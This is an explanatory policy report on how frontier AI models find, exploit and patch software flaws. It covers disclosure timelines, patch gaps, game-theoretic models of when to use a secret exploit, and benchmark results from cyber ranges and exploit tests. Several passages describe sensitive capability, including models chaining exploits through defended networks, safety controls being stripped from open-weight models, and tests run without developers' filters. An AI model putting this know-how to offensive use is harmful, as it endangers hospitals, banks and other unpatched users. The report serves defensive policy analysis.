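# Temporary cyber advantage from frontier AI: finding, exploiting and patching software flaws before others

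## Software flaws, exploits, patches and the AI systems that now find them

A temporary cyber advantage is the lead that a company or government holds while its AI can find and exploit software flaws that others miss. The lead ends when rivals get an equally good model, or when the people who run the affected machines patch them. Governments were collecting secret flaws for spying and sabotage long before language models existed, but AI has increased the supply. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that people used to take days or weeks to build a sophisticated attack tool, and that researchers have used AI models to produce one in hours. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, kept a new model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

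A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not intend. A login page that accepts a blank password has a vulnerability, but most programming mistakes, such as a button that does nothing, are not vulnerabilities. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and it can lose that status within a year.

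### The life of one flaw

Suppose in 2014 a volunteer adds a feature to Paperbox, a fictional program that opens email attachments. Paperbox is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse its code, and hospitals, banks and a few million other users come to depend on it. The new feature uses a number inside each attachment without checking it. A carefully prepared attachment can therefore give an attacker control of the mail server that opens it.

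Nobody notices the Paperbox flaw for twelve years. During that time it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) uses the term for flaws unknown to the developers, while IAPS uses it for flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists.) An attacker who finds the flaw then has the greatest advantage, because the hospitals have no fix to install and no reason to look for one.

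On day 0, a security researcher runs a frontier model over the Paperbox code and finds the mistake. She may not be the first to find it. Rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same flaw, can help either attackers or defenders. In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database engine SQLite that, according to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers had known about. The find was not wholly independent, because intelligence from Google's threat analysts had guided the search, but it allowed SQLite's developers to fix the flaw.

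By day 3 she has an exploit running on her own test machine. Maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, receive many false alarms, and a working exploit proves to them that the flaw is real. But an attacker who stole the exploit could use it to break into other people's machines.

On day 4 she writes to the maintainers and gives them 90 days to fix the flaw. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. AI companies now do this with flaws they find themselves, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how it reports flaws in other people's open-source and commercial software. The danger at this stage is a leak, which becomes more likely with each person who has to know. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities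 Exploitation* that maintainers and companies spent two months in 2026 privately preparing fixes for the web language PHP, but details got out before the planned date. OpenAI afterwards drew up a five-stage plan for such cases which, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, lets the maintainers decide who learns first.

The maintainers finish their fix and add it to the public code on day 24, but they have not yet released a new version. Anyone who compares the old and new code can now find the flaw, while every user still runs the vulnerable version. The time between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users is called the patch gap. For Paperbox, it is two weeks for users whose machines install the new version as soon as it is released, and longer for everyone else.

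The new version comes out on day 38, with a public notice and a CVE number, which is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning it is publicly known or already fixed but still open on machines that have not been updated. Attackers no longer need to be good at finding flaws, because they can learn from the notice where to look. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, by the Regional Security Operations Center, describes a WordPress case in which the attack came an hour and a half after the patch.

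Installing a patch is usually the slow part. A hospital cannot restart its systems whenever a volunteer project publishes an update, and somebody has to check that the update breaks nothing. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase within one week in November, which suggested that hurried patching was breaking things. The security vendor TXOne Networks surveyed 150 operators of industrial equipment, and only 15% applied patches monthly or more often (cited by IAPS). Nearly half named a lack of staff or expertise as a top barrier, and about as many named the fear of downtime. Some old equipment no longer has a maker to write patches.

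On day 130, most machines that run Paperbox have the fix. Patch time, the time from the discovery of a flaw until most affected systems run the fix, is therefore 130 days. More than two thirds of that time passed after the maintainers had finished their work, so faster discovery and repair help the hospital less than one might expect.

It is harder to measure how fast attackers move through the same stages. A widely repeated series, which IAPS reproduces from the tracking site Zero Day Clock, puts the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours as of April 2026. The time has surely fallen, but the size of the drop is questionable. The series counts only flaws for which an exploit turned up, and if it sorts them by year of disclosure, a flaw published in 2026 could not have shown a two-year delay by April. Practical advice has still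 changed with the trend. *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) warns that organizations may have hours to patch instead of days or weeks.

### Finding a flaw, building an exploit, running an operation

A model's "hacking ability" is better treated as three separate abilities, because a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

Discovery means finding a mistake in a program by reading or testing it. Exploitation means using that mistake to gain control, which is often much harder than it sounds. A web browser, for example, runs each page inside a sandbox, a sealed compartment that limits what the page's code can touch. One flaw may only get an attacker into the sandbox, so a useful exploit has to chain several flaws together. Operation is the whole campaign against a real organization: finding out which machines run the vulnerable software, delivering the exploit,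 and moving from the first machine to the one with the valuable data, all while defenders watch for intruders. Evaluators measure the ability to carry out operations on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range used by the UK's AI Security Institute imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, by IAPS's count. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's tests, in which Opus 4.6 almost never managed to build an exploit on its own but its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, often did. *GLM-5.3* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports a smaller gap for the Chinese company Z.ai's own model, which matched the leading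 American models at reproducing known flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws.

Who gains from a model depends on which of these steps it does well. The Paperbox maintainers need only discovery and a good repair. A spy who wants a bank's records needs an exploit and an operation, but can skip discovery and use published N-days if the bank is slow to patch. A model that is excellent at discovery alone should therefore help defenders more than attackers, unless someone skilled uses its findings to write the exploit by hand, and well-funded agencies employ people who can.

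### Two clocks

Patch time and catch-up time determine how much a lead helps a defender. Catch-up time is the number of months until a rival or less restricted model reaches the cyber ability of a given frontier model.

The definition includes "less restricted" because a lead depends on permission as well as skill. Developers train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, but give selected customers access to models that refuse fewer. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access: the ordinary public model, a version for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists who test systems by attacking them with the owner's consent. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public model. An early-access program goes further by giving chosen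 defenders a cyber-capable model that the public gets later or not at all.

Developers cannot restrict access to an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Users can remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Open-weight releases are therefore the natural marker for the end of a lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing center, found that the open-weight model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The two models were released about four months apart.

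It is tempting to say that defenders win if patch time is shorter than catch-up time. That flatters them, because the clocks do not start together. Catch-up time starts when the frontier model appears, and patch time starts only when someone uses it to find a particular flaw. Write C for catch-up time, P for patch time, and d for the delay between the model's appearance and the discovery. Most users are then safe before the rival model arrives only if

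d + P < C.

Say C is six months and P is Paperbox's 130 days, a little over four months. If the researcher finds the flaw one month in, most hospitals have the fix with a few weeks to spare. If she gets to Paperbox in month four, a rival with an equal model has more than two months to find and use the flaw while most machines are still unpatched. With thousands of programs in the queue, she will reach many of them this late.

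Even when the inequality holds, publishing a fix exposes defenders who have not yet installed it, because an attacker can learn the flaw from the fix without needing a frontier model to discover it. Paperbox users are exposed from day 24, when the repair appears in the public code, until they install it, however far behind the rival models are.

The holder of the lead could instead attack. It would keep the Paperbox flaw secret, build an exploit and use it against chosen targets. Slow patching would then work in its favor, and its access would last until somebody else found and reported the flaw, or a victim noticed the intrusion and worked out how it happened. The holder has to choose between the two uses for each flaw, because reporting it spoils the exploit, while keeping it secret leaves the holder's own hospitals vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

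The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process, or VEP, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw it knows of or keep it secret. American officials also have a doctrine for this choice called NOBUS, for "nobody but us", which holds that they may keep a flaw secret if no adversary is likely to find or use it. Both depend on guessing whether someone else will find the same flaw, which is harder when many people have capable AI models.

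Breaking into a rival's computers also does not by itself give an attacker power over the rival. Coercion means changing another party's behavior by threatening or inflicting harm. Copying a ministry's files is espionage, which may be very valuable, but the ministry has not yet changed its behavior.

### From DARPA's contest to the models of December 2026

Serious public testing of AI on this work began with defense. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs so that they could score the systems against a known list, and the systems could also find real flaws. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 of them, and found one real bug in SQLite (DARPA, 2024). At the final a year later, they found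 54 of 63 planted flaws (a total DARPA corrected from 70) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws, one of which the program's maintainers had discovered and fixed in parallel. An average task cost about $152. Because the scoring rewarded quick patches and accurate bug reports, the results are good evidence of how well the systems find and repair flaws, but very little evidence of whether they could break into a defended network.

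The SQLite bug from the semifinal led Google's Big Sleep, a joint project of its security researchers at Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, to pick SQLite as a target. The team gave its agent recent changes to the SQLite code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the changes had missed. Google Project Zero (2024) called the result the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable flaw of its kind in widely used software. The developers fixed the flaw the same day in October 2024, before it had reached any official release, so users did not have to install a patch. The team then tried to find the flaw again by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to make it crash, but had not found it after 150 processor-hours. The team still thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably do at least as well as the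 agent.

DARPA announced the winners of its final on August 8, 2025. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of serious flaws, and restricted it to an early-access program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI gave wider access, offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers that month, as Neowin reported. It followed with GPT-5.5 in late April and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on June 16. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On October 6, Anthropic opened its most capable models, by then including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security teams in three tiers of access. Emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, which runs about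 70% of the world's websites, came out on October 21, according to *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (McHugh and Burrows, 2026). The security firm Wiz had found both flaws independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The press began using the name "Black October". A major flaw in Java followed in November. That month, the year's count of published vulnerabilities passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to figures that Hendrix and Faler collected. By December 2026, the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

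## Models of how long a cyber lead lasts and when to use it

Using a secret flaw may reveal it, but saving it leaves time for someone else to find it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) present a small mathematical model of this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They had governments with stockpiles of zero-days in mind, but the model covers any means of getting into a particular target's computers, including a bribed insider. They call these means "resources".

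### Use it now or save it

In each period, say a year, the owner of a resource learns the current stakes, s, meaning how much it would gain by using the resource now. A war raises the stakes and a quiet year lowers them. The owner knows how often high stakes come up but cannot predict when. The model has four more quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next period if the owner uses it now.
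- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner saves it. (In the inequality d + P < C above, P meant patch time.)
- The discount, w, is what one unit of gain next period is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev take 0.9 as typical.
- Value, V, is what the resource is worth on average, before the owner learns the current stakes.

An owner that uses the resource gains s now and has a chance S of still holding it next period, so it gets s + wSV. An owner that saves the resource gets wPV. Using it is at least as good when s + wSV ≥ wPV, which rearranges to

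s ≥ T, where T = w(P − S)V.

P − S is how much using the resource raises the risk of losing it. If using it adds no risk, T is zero and the owner should use it for any gain.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner gets wSV in every period whatever it does, plus s if it uses the resource or T if it saves it. It picks the larger of s and T, which averages (1 + T²)/2, so

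V = wSV + (1 + T²)/2.

With w = 0.9, S = 0.3 and a persistence of 0.9, the two equations give V ≈ 0.82 and T ≈ 0.44, so the owner holds back in 44% of periods. If persistence falls to 0.5, V drops to about 0.70 and T to about 0.13, and the owner holds back in only 13% of periods. A flaw that rivals will probably find soon is therefore worth using even when the stakes are low.

Axelrod and Iliev thought persistence was close to 1 for browser flaws, because researchers had rarely found the same flaw twice. They also predicted that if people searched harder, persistence would fall, owners would use their resources sooner and at lower stakes, and prices on the zero-day market would drop. Frontier models greatly increase the amount of searching. If the theory is right, governments with old stockpiles now have a reason to use them before AI finds the same flaws.

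The model treats persistence as constant, which fits an AI lead badly. A lead ends when a rival model arrives, and the flaw's chances of staying secret may then drop suddenly. Working backward from the end of the lead can account for this. Suppose the rival is certain to expose the flaw after the current period. The owner gains nothing by waiting, so the threshold is zero and the flaw is worth the average stakes, 0.5. One period earlier, with P = 0.9 and S = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.27. In the periods before that it is 0.36, then 0.40, and it approaches 0.44 when the deadline is distant. The threshold therefore falls most near the end of the lead, when the owner has more reason to use the flaw even for lower stakes, provided the owner can see the end coming.

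Waiting is more worthwhile when the stakes are occasionally very high. In an example from Axelrod and Iliev, a die roll sets the stakes, with w = 0.9, P = 0.9 and S half of P. If the stakes equal the number rolled, the owner should use the resource on a 3 or higher. If the six faces instead represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for a 5 or a 6. International politics is more like the second case, since a war matters far more than an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens in quiet times, when a patient attacker may be waiting.

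The model has little historical support. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to three cyber cases, including the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet program, and judge the timing reasonable in each. They also judge an economic case, China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, to be premature because importers then invested in other suppliers and China could not repeat the threat. But nobody had measured stealth or persistence before these decisions. To explain why China spied on foreign companies when the stakes were only moderate, they suggest that its resources had low persistence or high stealth. If these values can be chosen after the fact, the model can fit nearly any decision.

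Axelrod and Iliev's model also leaves out several things that matter for AI. A victim may retaliate, which lowers the gain from an attack and could make it negative. They mention political costs of this kind but leave a model in which two sides attack each other to future work.

The owner of a frontier model also knows of many software flaws and can look for more. The faster it can replace a lost exploit, the less reason it has to save any one of them. Suppose it has a 50% chance of replacing a lost exploit before the next period. In the example with P = 0.9, this raises stealth from 0.3 to 0.65 and persistence only from 0.9 to 0.95, so the threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.37. With a 90% chance of replacement, the threshold falls to 0.17.

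The 2014 model's most important omission is the option to report the flaw and get it fixed. When a rival is about to find the flaw, keeping it secret is worth less to the owner, and a patch is worth more because the rival could soon use the flaw against the owner's own hospitals. A short lead is therefore a reason to disclose early as well as a reason to attack early, but the model covers only the decision to attack.

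### Patching before rivals arrive

A defender with a lead wants to know how many systems will still be open when rivals get an equal model. Suppose half of the remaining exposed systems install the fix every h months, and the rival model arrives L months after the fix comes out. The share still open is

2^(−L/h).

At the end of a six-month lead, 12.5% of systems are still open if h is 2 months, and 71% if h is 12 months. These figures illustrate how much the result depends on h and are not a forecast. Time spent finding the flaw and writing the fix reduces L. If that takes three of the six months, the share still open when h is 2 months rises from 12.5% to 35%.

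Reducing the share of unpatched systems to 1% takes about 6.6 times h, which is 13 months for the fast group and more than six years for the slow one. These figures are optimistic, since some old equipment will never get a patch.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the two arrival times as random. Chosen defenders get the model first and finish deploying protection after an average of 1/μ years. Adversaries get a substitute after an average of 1/λ years, by stealing the model, copying it or using a foreign one. The developer releases the model to everyone after τ years. The chance that a defender finishes before both the adversaries and the public get access is

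μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working, and even an unlimited one would have about the same chance. Commey's baseline assumptions are more favorable. Defenders need about five months and adversaries just over a year, so a six-month head start works about 60% of the time. Both sets of inputs are assumptions, and someone would have to measure how fast the chosen defenders actually deploy fixes before the formula could be of much use for a real program.

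Another problem, which Commey's title points to, is that withholding a model only delays people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency may be able to steal or copy one quickly, while a small hospital has to wait for the public release. The restriction would then delay the hospital longer than the agency.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model each step of the race. In each weekly round, a defender tries to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Each side's chance of success at each step depends on which AI model it has. They estimate that with Claude Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% chance per week of finding a given flaw. The attacker then has a 26% chance per week of completing an exploit, while the defender has a 31% chance of writing a patch and a 37% chance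 of testing it.

At these rates, the attacker takes about 7 weeks on average to get a working exploit for a single flaw, and the defender takes about 10 to finish a patch. So if both sides get Mythos on the same day, the attacker usually finishes first. An attacker who still has only Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender can ship the patch a week or two before the exploit is ready, though users still have to install it.

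Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but hardly benefit when both sides' models improve. When they upgraded both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed. Giving the defender Mythos 24 weeks before the attacker brought attack frequency back down to 0.27.

The direction of this result is plausible, but I would not plan around the 24-week figure. It is for two flaws; for one flaw the best window was 12 weeks, and real maintainers have queues of thousands. The success rates are guesses that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five expert personas. The penalty for delaying release was a modeling choice. Landolt and colleagues also assumed that every system has the patch after about 63 days, which is the software industry's average time to fix a flaw,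 so their model leaves out everyone who installs patches late. In their game, the attacker stays a full generation behind until the developer chooses to end that gap. A four-month gap, like the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, would end a 24-week window early.

### Do flaws run out?

A defender who searches first gains most if the search can find a large share of all existing flaws. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, asked whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix leaves attackers noticeably fewer to find. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones, so fixing the American finds will hardly slow China down. The security writer Dan Geer had proposed that the US government buy all the flaws on the market and have them fixed, which could only work if flaws were fairly scarce.

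Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were easier to find than others, so different people keep finding the easy ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a third answer. A heavily searched program such as the Chrome browser can run low on flaws, but there is an enormous amount of other code, and it changes quickly.

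The best-known data come from *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), which studied the operating system OpenBSD. It responded to Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, which questioned whether hunting for flaws improves software at all. Rescorla had looked at four operating systems and found no convincing fall in the rate of reported flaws in three of them. *Milk or Wine* traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, back to the versions that introduced them. The oldest version studied already contained 87 of them. Reports of those 87 flaws fell from 39 to 33 to 15 across three equal spans of the study period.

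So old code does get safer, but slowly. The median lifetime of an old flaw in OpenBSD was at least 2.6 years, and other software may do worse because OpenBSD's developers cared unusually about security. The study could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws, so reports may have fallen partly because people lost interest. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

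In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested estimating how many flaws remain in a program the way biologists count frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, keep them out of the pond, and try again with the same effort. If the first catch is 78 and the second is 57, the catch has shrunk by 27%, so the first round took about 27% of the frogs and the pond began with about 290. The method requires equal effort in both rounds, which is hard to arrange with human bug hunters. Running an AI model twice on the same program with the same budget comes much closer. But the estimate would cover only the flaws that model can find. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Mythos found roughly ten times as many Firefox flaws as Opus 4.6 had, so when one model finds no more flaws in a program, the next model may still find some.

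Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. Say a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, all at random. The attacker can then expect to hold

A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that the defender missed. Take 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, it has 25. If each finds 90, it is back to 9, and if each finds all 100 it has none. More searching by both sides helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. Nobody knows N for any large program, so nobody knows which half AI has reached. Chrome may well be past the middle, and a hospital's billing software probably is not.

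The same formula shows how much a defender gains by searching first. If it finds and fixes 60 of 100 flaws before its rival starts, 40% of the flaws the rival finds will still be exploitable. If there are 10,000 flaws, more than 99% will be. Fixing a flaw is therefore less useful when flaws are plentiful, but keeping one secret is safer. A rival that finds 60 of 100 flaws has a 60% chance of finding the secret one, compared with less than 1% if there are 10,000.

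Random searching is the weak assumption here. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, and that this overlap favors the defender. If two similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, a defender's early sweep removes the ones a rival would have found first, even if thousands of others remain. This seems to me the best argument for giving defenders a head start when flaws are plentiful, though the head start protects them only against rivals of about the same ability.

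Garfinkel and Dafoe also count a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but attackers can still exploit it on systems that haven't installed the patch. Suppose a defender finds 80 of 100 flaws and releases all the fixes six months before a rival arrives. If half the remaining unpatched systems install each fix every two months, a randomly chosen flaw on a randomly chosen system has a 30% chance of still being open when the rival arrives. If it takes twelve months for half the systems to install each fix, the chance is 77%, even though the defender found just as many flaws.

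### When discovery outruns repair

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of hidden flaws that shrinks as defenders find them and grows as programmers write code. In the model, the found flaws join a repair queue, which gets longer whenever flaws are found faster than the repair team can handle them.

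In an invented example, programmers add 10 flaws a month and defenders find 2% of the hidden ones each month. The pool of hidden flaws settles at 500, where finds match additions. If AI then makes the search ten times faster, defenders at first find 100 flaws a month, but the rate falls back to 10 as the pool shrinks to 50. During that decline they find 450 flaws beyond the 10 added each month. A team that can fix 15 a month needs seven and a half years to clear the backlog, while one that can fix 60 needs less than seven months, so only the second could hope to finish within a typical lead.

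Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through a network of 260 connected systems. In a network with a few central hubs, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections by 60% gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. These results conflict with the abstract, which says that separating systems can reduce the spread more than faster repair does in such networks. Faghani did not fit the simulation to any real organization, so the scores are only useful for comparing the options with each other.

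Attackers also attract other attackers, as working exploits get shared and copied. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this as a branching process, in which each active attacker can draw in more. The expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so speed at one does not make up for slowness at the other. Suppose the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every month, while half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every two months. The number of attackers multiplied by the number of unpatched systems then doubles every two months, even though patching never stops. In reality, attackers eventually lose interest or run out of victims, and the paper includes a version in which their interest fades.

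## Laboratory tests of how well the strongest AI systems find and exploit flaws

Most evidence on the size of an AI developer's lead comes from controlled tests, in which a model attacks software that the testers have set up. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in such tests at building exploits. Whether it was also far ahead at finding flaws is still in dispute.

### A company network with nobody defending it

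The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs two kinds of test. In its short tasks, a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text called a flag. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

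The second kind of test is the cyber range. AISI's range, The Last Ones, is a company network with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it, and AISI counts the steps it completes. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

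That test used an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 did about as well, and some people concluded that Anthropic had no real lead. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two equally good models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of a lead. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

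AISI's short tasks are now too easy to distinguish between the leading models. AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI cannot tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and both models can solve them all. Mythos Preview did so every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI lifted a tight limit on tokens.

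The ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks after someone has given it access. Defenders could lower the scores a great deal. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of getting caught, an attacker would complete all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that finishes 6 in 10 undefended attempts would then succeed in about 12% of defended ones. With a 1% chance per step, it would succeed in about 43%. These detection rates are invented, and the tests cannot supply real ones because, as of July 2026, AISI was still running its ranges without defenders or penalties for alarms.

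### From a crash to a working exploit

*CyberGym* (2025) is a collection of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. A model gets a program's code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. The best systems scored about 20% in 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

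Those close scores don't show that the models are about equally capable. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch suspects that the leading models have essentially reached the test's ceiling. Making a program crash is also much easier than taking control of it.

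*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the route from a crash to full control into 16 steps. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a description and the code that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit with V8's normal defenses switched on. Software checks each step, and the model's result for each flaw combines the steps it reached in three tries. At the top step, the exploit runs code of the attacker's choice, although in a real browser that code would still be inside an outer sandbox.

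*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit that retrieves a protected flag. An AI judge checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw and not an easier one. Wang and colleagues first ran the test with standard defenses off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved.

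| Model | ExploitBench: flaws triggered (of 41) | ExploitBench: full exploits | ExploitGym: exploits, defenses off (of 898) | ExploitGym: exploits, defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 18 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 0 | 120 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends heavily on what is counted. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had 226 successful break-ins and GPT-5.5 had 210, including those through other flaws the models found along the way. The totals fall to 157 and 120 when only the assigned flaws count, and to 45 and 21 with defenses on. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 completed one full exploit, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. The lead was therefore small on easy targets and large on well-protected ones, which a spy agency would care about most.

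GPT-5.5 did better on some targets, however. It exploited 22 Linux kernel flaws, compared with 12 for Mythos Preview, and it exploited 26 targets in ExploitGym that no other model exploited. The conditions also differed slightly, because Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests and that model had an extra file of instructions.

More time helped the strongest model most. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits, while Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 after the first half hour. Lee and Brumley likewise found that the weaker models got stuck at very different points, often with many turns left. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, however, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

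Changing the software around the models had mixed effects. Lee and Brumley sent reminders during the task, such as a prompt to continue when a model gave up early. The reminders raised the number of flaws with which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8 from 13 to 22, but cut Gemini's from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview's full exploits fell from 18 to 16. OpenAI's coding tool reduced GPT-5.5's cost to $10 per attempt. None of these changes brought another model close to Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits.

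Most users could not have repeated the ExploitGym results, because Wang and colleagues had special access to the models without the developers' usual safety filters. With OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit on any task. The scores are better evidence of what a trusted customer or someone who had stolen the model could do.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen of these benchmarks into one index. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same set of scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited even with defenses off, so Epoch set 65% as the perfect score before computing the index. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits, 17% of the full list, therefore count as 27% of what was possible.

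Epoch then drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview estimate is for the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains much of the disagreement that spring.

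Rivals may need less than seven months to catch up with a model that is seven months ahead of trend, because they may be ahead of trend themselves or improve faster than it. On the central estimates, Mythos Preview reached in April a level that the trend would have reached in November. GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, reached a level that the trend would have reached in late July. The gap between the two models was therefore three or four months of ordinary progress, and it could have been much smaller because the intervals overlap.

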